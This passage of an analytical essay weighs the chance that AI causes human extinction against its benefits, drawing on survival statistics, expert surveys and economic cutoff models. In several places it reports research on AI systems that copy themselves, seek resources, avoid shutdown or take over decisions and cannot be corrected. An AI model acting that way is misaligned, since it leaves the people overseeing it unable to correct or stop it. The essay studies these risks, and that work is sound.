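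Our survival also suggests an upper limit on the risk. If every technology on the list had carried a risk above 11.7 per cent, humanity would have had less than one chance in twenty of surviving them all. This figure is the usual 95 per cent upper bound, found by solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05.

By the threshold formula, a risk of 3.8 per cent is worth taking unless catastrophe would be more than 25 times as bad as success would be good. At 11.7 per cent, about 7.5 times is enough to rule it out. (The economist Charles Jones derives cutoffs like these from a model of growth, and they fall on either side of 3.8 per cent depending on how fast extra consumption loses value.)

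Part of the 3.8 per cent comes from Laplace's starting assumption. Before any cases are counted, his rule gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which implies that farming, when it began, had an even chance of ending humanity. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1 and cuts the estimate to 2 per cent.

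The number of technologies counted matters even more. Bekar and colleagues report that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, namely steam, electrification and, less certainly, information technology. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asks why the list includes the wheel but not the ball-bearing, the pulley or the lever, and doubts that "factory production" is a technique. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed human life more deeply than electricity or the internal combustion engine did on their own. If AI's effects turn out to be that large, only two past cases are comparable. The table applies the same two formulas to each count.

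| Past cases | Number | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | 2 | 25% | 78% |
| Shortest list of general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list | 24 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Inventions of every kind (an invented round number) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Counting only the two great revolutions gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, while including inventions as minor as the stapler gives 0.1 per cent. Nobody should believe either figure on this basis, because both depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class.

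### Are the cases alike?

All of these calculations assume that each technology carried the same unknown risk. But Lipsey and his colleagues chose the technologies for features such as a wide range of uses and a lack of close substitutes, not for similar levels of risk. They deliberately left a technology's effects on the wider economy out of the definition. Lasers, for example, meet all six criteria in their later review, but caused little upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy.

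The assumption may make AI look too dangerous. We know from how wheels work that they could never have killed everyone, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for this knowledge. The real risk of extinction from most of the technologies on the list was probably close to zero, and if AI is like them, its risk is far below 3.8 per cent.

It may also make AI look too safe. None of the 24 technologies could have killed everyone, so surviving them is poor evidence about a technology that perhaps could. The first eight on the list, up to the water wheel, were in use before the fifteenth century, when people could not spread anything quickly to every continent. Later technologies reach further and do more, and AI's dangers, if they are real, come from abilities that none of the others had.

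The list also leaves out nuclear weapons. They transformed war and diplomacy, but, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, scholars do not generally count them or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies. If we add nuclear weapons as a 25th survival, Laplace's estimate falls from 3.8 to 3.7 per cent. It should not fall, because near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 give us no reason to think powerful technologies are safer than we had thought. Under Laplace's rule, a narrow escape counts the same as any other survival, so nuclear weapons and the water wheel are equally strong evidence of safety.

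The record also depends on whose survival we count. The three-masted sailing ship is on the list because it made regular trade across the oceans possible. European ships also brought smallpox and measles to the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people there had died by 1600 from disease, war and societal collapse, roughly a tenth of the world's population. The same kind of ship carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. These harms disabled whole civilisations, though they did not cause human extinction. If we count them as one catastrophe in 24 cases, Laplace's rule gives a 2/26, or 7.7 per cent, chance that the next such technology causes one. A fair objection is that germs caused most of the deaths and the ships only carried them, but AI would also be only a contributor to much of the harm people fear from it.

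### The anthropic shadow

The clean record is also subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. However dangerous technology has been, anyone who looks back at its history will find no human extinctions, because an extinction would have left nobody to look.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines this effect for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen by counting past ones. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a giant eruption in a given period, where life survives such an eruption only one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 with anyone to study the geology, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, have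 an eruption to find. Survivors who took one in eleven as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

If a type of disaster always kills everyone, nobody will ever find one in their own past. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe us out. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2005 about the Earth's four billion years without a sterilising catastrophe. If intelligent life takes that long to evolve, any intelligent beings will find that their planet has avoided such a catastrophe for that long, even if most planets do not.

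Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He thinks the argument leaves out the evidence from having survived so long. In the example, if the true rate is 50 per cent, a planet has a 55 per cent chance of surviving each period and about one chance in 156,000 of surviving 20 of them. If the true rate is one in eleven, its chance of surviving all 20 is about 18 per cent. So people who know their planet has survived 20 periods already have a strong reason to think eruptions are rare.

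He shows that the two effects cancel out. Let r be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to:

rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last part does not contain r, so how deadly eruptions are does not affect which value of r fits the history best. That value is k/n, the frequency the survivors observed, just as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips.

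Survivorship bias is real in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, she learns nothing about the diet from none of them having had a fatal heart attack. But if she had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a lot. Thomas tests which case humanity resembles by imagining a Martian called Jill, whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. Jill could have found that a volcano had killed everyone on Earth. She finds that it hasn't, and concludes that such eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that an Earthling called Jack should reach the same conclusion because he has the same evidence, even though he could never have found that everyone had died.

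Thomas expects other philosophers to dispute the step that treats eruptions exactly like coin flips. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and this difference matters on some theories of how to reason about who one is. He thinks it would be odd if we had to settle that issue before estimating any ordinary chance, and I find this convincing.

If he is right, all 24 past technologies count as evidence, but even then Laplace's rule leaves open a risk of several per cent. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the evidence is weaker. For AI, this dispute therefore matters less than whether AI resembles those technologies.

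### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are inventions that do good, and many grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot un-invent things, so they could not put it back.

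Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which only governments have managed to build because the materials are so hard to make. Nobody could have known this before physicists understood fission. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some people want to kill as many others as they can, and only a few of them could have destroyed city after city. In his view, humanity avoided this through luck, since no policy had made uranium difficult to enrich.

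Bostrom's urn analogy shows that surviving so far does not prove there are no black balls, but it does not show how many there are. If the balls come out in random order, thousands of harmless draws are strong evidence that black ones are rare. Bostrom's argument is stronger if the order is not random, and there is some reason to think it isn't, because inventors build on earlier inventions and tend to give people more power as they go. Earlier draws would then be weak evidence about later ones.

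Some balls also make others less dangerous, as vaccines do. The writer in Persuasion argues that AI will be one of these. It might help people design a vaccine that works against every dangerous virus, or stop an asteroid. The writer says the usual warnings become much more plausible when you replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". Sounding plausible doesn't make a claim likely, but the writer is right that AI could also reduce risk. The threshold formula should therefore use the risk that AI adds minus the risk that it removes.

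We can estimate an upper limit on how much natural extinction risk AI could remove. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall reasoned in 2019 that our species would be extremely unlikely to have lasted about 200,000 years if the natural risk of extinction were higher than about 7 in 100,000 a year. They also worried about the anthropic shadow, though Thomas argues that they didn't need to. At that rate, the risk over a century is about 0.7 per cent, so if AI ended every natural threat to human existence for the next hundred years, it would offset at most 0.7 percentage points of the risk it adds. A larger offset would have to come from reducing human-made dangers such as engineered viruses, and Thomas admits that people could also use AI to design those.

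### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far L has been a single finite number. In 2009, Martin Weitzman asked what happens when the possible loss has no upper limit.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. They often make its value proportional to c^(−γ), where c is how much a person consumes and γ determines how fast the value falls as consumption rises. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much. Imagine a series of possible futures, each with half the consumption of the one before. To decide how much to save for them, we multiply the value of an extra dollar in each future by that future's probability and add up the results.

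If each future is a tenth as likely as the one before, each term in the sum is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times the last, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, each term is twice the last, and the total is infinite. Weitzman showed that when people have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, the chances of extreme outcomes can shrink too slowly for the total to be finite. Statisticians call this slow decline a fat tail. Taken literally, his result, which he called the dismal theorem, implies that people should give up almost everything they have now for a little protection against the very worst futures. He was writing mainly about the climate, but his list of other dangers that might have fat tails included "runaway computer systems".

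William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of disasters has to shrink slowly as they get worse, consumption has to be able to fall towards zero, and the harm to people has to grow without limit as consumption falls. If any of these conditions fails, the result is no longer infinite. The theorem would also be impossible to follow as a rule, because people would have to spend nearly everything on asteroid defence and then nearly everything again on the next danger with a fat tail. In practice, people accept small chances of death, for example when they cross a road.

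For human extinction, I think Nordhaus has the stronger argument, because everyone alive can die only once. That limits L unless we count endless future generations, and with any limit we can again compare p with G/(G + L). Weitzman knew that a limit would remove the infinity, but he replied that the result would still depend heavily on where the limit was set. He was right, and this makes a precise figure hard to give. A cost-benefit study of AI that ignores the worst cases because they are unlikely may omit most of the expected loss.

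### Were past alarms false?

The other historical argument is that civilisation has outlasted many predictions that technology was about to destroy it. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, reviews a century of them. After the First World War, people expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later predictions concerned nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, toxic pollution, a planet too hot to live on and, most recently, AI.

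Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. First, careful thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle. Someone then paints a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, activists and film-makers drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public gets bored. In particular, he thinks people fill the gap between "this could happen" and "this will happen soon" with models built on guesses.

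He finds only one similar fear from before 1914, the worry that coal would run out, which interested intellectuals and hardly anyone else. The economist William Stanley Jevons set out this worry in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal use was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, and Jevons calculated that at this rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. He thought that nothing could replace coal, and that long before 1961 miners would have to dig so deep that it would become too expensive for growth to continue.

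British coal output peaked at about 287 million tons in 1913, and oil and gas later replaced much of the coal. Jevons's warning, one of the most famous false alarms, was wrong about the fuel but roughly right about Britain's decline. He predicted that Britain would grow more slowly and fall behind countries with more coal, especially the United States, not that civilisation would end. Britain did fall behind the United States, though coal was only part of the reason.

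Other alarms were wrong in different ways, and some were not wrong at all.

| Alarm | What happened | Wrong or averted? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight (1942) | Physicists calculated that it could not, and tested the bomb | Wrong |
| Bombing will end European civilisation (1930s) | Bombers destroyed cities, and Europe rebuilt them | Wrong about the end, right about the bombing |
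| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (1968) | Food production grew faster than population | Mostly wrong, partly because plant breeders had already begun to develop better crops |
| CFCs will destroy the ozone layer (1974) | Governments phased them out | Averted |
| Computers will fail on 1 January 2000 (1990s) | Few serious failures, after enormous repair work | Disputed |
| Nuclear war will end civilisation (since 1945) | No nuclear war so far | Unsettled |

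To tell a false alarm from an averted catastrophe, we need to know what would have happened if nobody had acted. For the ozone layer, Paul Newman and colleagues used a simulation to estimate this in 2009. They found that if the use of CFCs and similar gases had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. For the year 2000 computer bug, we can compare countries. Some that spent far less on repairs than the United States also had few serious failures, so part of the work was probably unnecessary. But those countries often depended less on old computers, and they could copy fixes that others had paid for.

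Palladium's survey includes several averted harms. Landau-Taylor writes that the normal operation of industry was perfectly able to solve pollution, citing clean rivers, the end of acid rain and the replacement of CFCs. He also says that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law. These cases are encouraging because they show that people can deal with a dangerous side effect at a reasonable cost, but they don't show that the people who complained about the smog were mistaken. If AI turns out well because engineers took the warnings seriously, some people will probably still call those warnings false alarms.

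His example of nuclear winter is also less settled than he suggests. He says the models behind it have held up badly, but in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause famines that kill more than 5 billion people. Critics dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

Even if every past alarm had been false, that would not make AI safer than it otherwise looks. Suppose people raise an alarm about nine out of ten harmless technologies and about every dangerous one. Hearing an alarm then raises the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.11 (1 divided by 0.9). Such an alarm is nearly worthless as evidence, so Landau-Taylor is right that public fear should not impress us, but it gives us no reason to feel reassured either. To find out whether the danger is real, we would have to examine the reasons behind the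 alarm, as physicists did in the 1940s when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the air.

Warnings of extinction also suffer from the selection effect. A false one stays on the list for later writers to laugh at, and a true one would leave no later writers. (By Thomas's reasoning, the long run of failed predictions is still some evidence that such warnings are usually wrong.)

Landau-Taylor concedes much of this. He says that we should judge each prediction on its technical merits, that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and that we are surely closer to such a disaster now than in 1918. He mainly asks for an argument about AI with no important step missing. That is reasonable to ask of anyone who is certain of doom, but someone who puts the risk at only 3 per cent does not need every step to be certain.

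### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The median answer gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. About two thirds thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, including many who also saw some chance of an extremely bad one.

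Respondents' answers depended on how the question was worded. Asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a median of 5 per cent. A different group, asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control the AI, gave 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give an even chance that they could do every occupation until 2116.

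Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond than those who think the subject is silly. Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field (2025), 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and not being switched off. This idea is central to the case for worrying about loss of control.

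Palladium dismisses such surveys, citing Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock on when it is useful to combine forecasts. But Karger and Tetlock have themselves worked on some of the most careful studies of AI risk that use this method, at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly changed their estimates. Nobody knows whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to events that have never happened.

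In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They read, talked and answered questions for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The best one was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

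Most of the gap came from the two sides' different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard, so they wanted strong evidence before believing in a catastrophe this century. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was a strong reason to expect trouble. The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer than their forecasts for this century. Over the longer period, the sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome for humanity, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

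## Economic models: how much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

People who agree about the chance of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to take it, and the threshold G/(G + L) can't settle the question until they put a number on L. Measuring L in lost income gave the absurd result that a 90 per cent chance of extinction could be worth taking. Economists have a better measure in their estimates of how much money people will give up to avoid a small chance of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses those estimates to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. An economics journal published the paper in 2024, and several later models build on it.

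### The price of a year of life

Employers have to pay people more to do dangerous work. If each of 10,000 workers wants an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, their employers pay an extra $10 million in total, and one worker is expected to die. American government agencies value a life at roughly that amount. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

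In Jones's simple model, people run an AI system for T years. Their consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the higher amount for ever. Let u(c) be how good a year is for someone who consumes c, with death counted as zero. The expected value of running AI for T years is then proportional to:

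e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running it slightly longer adds a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. People should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which Jones calls v(c). The population size and the discount rate cancel out because each affects the potential gains and losses in the same proportion.

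Since v is about 6 in the United States today, AI is worth starting only if the yearly extinction risk, δ, is below g/6. For growth of 10 per cent a year, the limit is about 1.7 per cent. Economists dispute whether AI could ever produce such growth, and Jones chose the figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. For growth of 2 per cent, the American average over the past 150 years, the limit is 0.33 per cent.

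How long people should continue depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Economists call it risk aversion, because someone who gains little from extra consumption will not risk much to get it. Suppose that g is 10 per cent, δ is 1 per cent and today's consumption is 1. People should then stop when v has risen from 6 to 10.

With γ = 1, both u and v equal 6 + ln(c). For v to reach 10, ln(c) must reach 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. In this model, people should therefore accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

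With γ = 2, u is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. People should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 per cent risk.

If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should start, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up both values. Someone with γ = 1 who is unsure which value is right therefore doesn't know whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction or none.

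### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

The results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 differ so much because the value of a year of life has a ceiling only when γ = 2. In that case, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Somebody offered unlimited consumption for life would gain only a sixth of what they already have, and should refuse if the offer came with more than a one in seven chance of immediate death. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, so a large enough fortune can outweigh any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1. Jones's slides from August 2025 give an everyday reason for that assumption, which is that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

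Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to accept extinction risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start using AI at a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average would start only if the yearly risk were below 0.8 per cent.

But the same formula gives absurd results at low incomes. When c falls below one seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c becomes negative, implying that life at that income is worse than death. More than half of the world's people live on less than that, and hardly any of them would agree. The formula may describe an average American fairly well, but extinction would kill everyone, and the model does not give a sensible value for what most people would lose.

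### What longer lives would change

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. If AI is adopted safely, consumption grows by 10 per cent. People discount the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. With γ = 2 and a yearly death rate m, the value of the future is:

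7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from now on. The second subtracts what people lose because they have not yet reached the ceiling, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Without AI the formula gives 350 − 25 = 325, and with AI it gives 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The highest chance of extinction worth accepting, called the existential-risk cutoff, is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

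Now suppose AI also helps doctors cure enough diseases to halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The value of a future with AI rises to 458, and the cutoff rises to 29 per cent. Jones also calculated the cutoff for other values of γ and for the extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
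|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives count for so much because each extra year is worth as much as the last, whereas the benefit of extra money shrinks as it approaches a ceiling. From one person's point of view, a lower chance of dying of cancer can also offset a higher chance of dying because of AI. With γ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26 per cent extinction risk even if AI added nothing to growth, so the extra wealth contributes only about 3 of the 29 percentage points.

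This matters for the comparison with fossil fuels because the cheap mental work that Epstein predicts would mostly mean more goods and more free time. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 or 3, such gains justify an extinction risk of only a few per cent for people already as rich as Americans. Better medicine could justify much more, but fossil fuels are a weaker precedent there, since much of the past improvement in health came from vaccines and sewers. Jones's cutoffs are also based on comparing adopting AI with doing without it. If narrower systems built for medical research could find the same cures more safely, longer lives would not be a reason to take the larger risk.

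Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the cutoff falls towards zero as people discount the future less, because they place more value on the future they are risking for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the cutoff, in one of Jones's examples to about 91 per cent. Jones explains why with a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so anyone who simply adds up everybody's welfare should accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. That conclusion rests on the disputed ethical view that a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good.

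### Extinction after a delay

Jones assumes that AI either kills everyone at the start or never does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for the possibility that it happens later. By transformative AI they mean something stricter than most writers do, AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They split the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives within some period
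- p₂, that it takes over society's main decisions
- p₃, that its goals then conflict with human welfare
- p₄, that AI whose goals are good at first cannot be corrected when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light

The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future, is then:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the chance of doom is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner warn that scenarios with similar chances of doom can otherwise be very different. In another of their illustrations, AI is certain to arrive, has an 80 per cent chance of taking over, and has only a 10 per cent chance of each kind of failure. The chance of doom is 15 per cent, but the chance of what they call cornucopia, in which AI takes over and everything goes well, is about 65 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the first case.

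Growiec and Prettner claim that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Managers, officials and generals think slowly compared with computers, so as long as people make the important decisions, they slow everything else down. Growth would still rise if people stayed in charge, but by less. If this is right, the futures with the largest gains are also the ones in which people have given up the power to correct mistakes. The claim probably overstates how sharp the choice is, since a company could automate nearly all its routine decisions and still have people approve a few important ones, though it would move somewhat more slowly. The model also leaves out any danger from AI without a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

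They conclude that a government acting for humanity would pay a great deal to remove even a small chance of doom, and might prefer to do without transformative AI if it could not reduce that chance to zero. As in Jones's model, unbounded utility can reverse the second conclusion. Both papers' cautious results depend on assuming that utility has an upper bound, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

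### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) supposes that AI is coming anyway. He starts from the same value of a life, $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. He adds that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit the damage from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

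How much to spend on reducing extinction risk depends on how far the spending would lower it. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Unlimited spending could reduce that to 0.5 per cent, and spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75 per cent. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

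Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
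| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Averaged across the simulations, people should spend 8.1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, or about $2.4 trillion in the United States. In 65 per cent of the simulations they should spend at least 1 per cent, and in a third of them nothing. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the average rises to 20.7 per cent. Counting a future generation as large as the present one instead raises the average from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent.

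A rough test of whether to spend anything on reducing the risk is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the amount people would pay to remove all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing. In the main case, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.3 if the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and to 0.6 if the spending is five times less effective.

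The model's weakest input is how effectively spending reduces the risk. Economists can observe what people will pay to avoid a dangerous job, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The average of 8.1 per cent of GDP, about $2.4 trillion a year, mostly reflects how Jones spread his guesses, and it would be hard to find enough qualified researchers to spend that much usefully. In his slides, Jones makes a smaller claim, that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Someone who thinks the risk is near 1 per cent and that research helps at all could reasonably accept that.

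### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point about longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence to a heart operation that may kill a patient who will certainly die of heart disease without it, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine changes radically, which superintelligence might make possible.

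He assumes that people today can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, raises life expectancy if:

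(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. At that level of risk, people now alive would break even in expected years of life, if their only choices were to launch now or never and if success gave each of them 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is not an estimate of the danger, and Bostrom doesn't recommend running a risk of that size.

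The other assumptions matter too. Jones discounts the future, while Bostrom's first model does not. With Bostrom's death rate of 0.07 per cent and γ = 2, Jones's second model gives a cutoff of about 50 per cent. Bostrom later assumes that people value each extra year less when they already have many, but he uses a γ of 0.26, taken from research on health choices. This change alone lowers his cutoff only from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent.

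Most of the paper is about when to launch, since waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. In the basic version, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe is larger than the yearly chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed. The multiplication is needed because people who die waiting lose only what a successful launch would have given them. (Strictly, the fall can be slightly smaller than that, because anyone who waits also gets to live through the year.) If the death rate is 2.5 per cent a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and researchers reduce the remaining risk at a continuous rate r, people should launch when the risk has fallen to:

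(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + r)

The table applies this rule to a system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because people would die waiting for it. The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best delay in the first row rises from zero to about 29 years. Bostrom then assumes that life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, which makes most launch dates earlier again.

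Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before wide deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could push development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

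The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 and ill may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes to give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the people who are worst off, who are often old, sick or poor, it should launch sooner.

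### Who is left out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this infuriating, partly because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about the far future. He writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He also complains that if anyone calls its conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and it is fine to study one consideration at a time. But Häggström's complaint is reasonable, because the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on counting only people alive now.

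A rough calculation shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose that, for each person alive today, future people would live a total of 100,000 years if humanity survived. Adding those years to both sides of Bostrom's inequality gives (1 − x) × 101,400 > 100,040, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If superintelligence also made each of those future years twice as good, the limit would rise to about 50 per cent. These limits all assume that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. If the present generation instead waited thirty years to make the system safer, future people would lose very little, but many people now alive would die before they could benefit.

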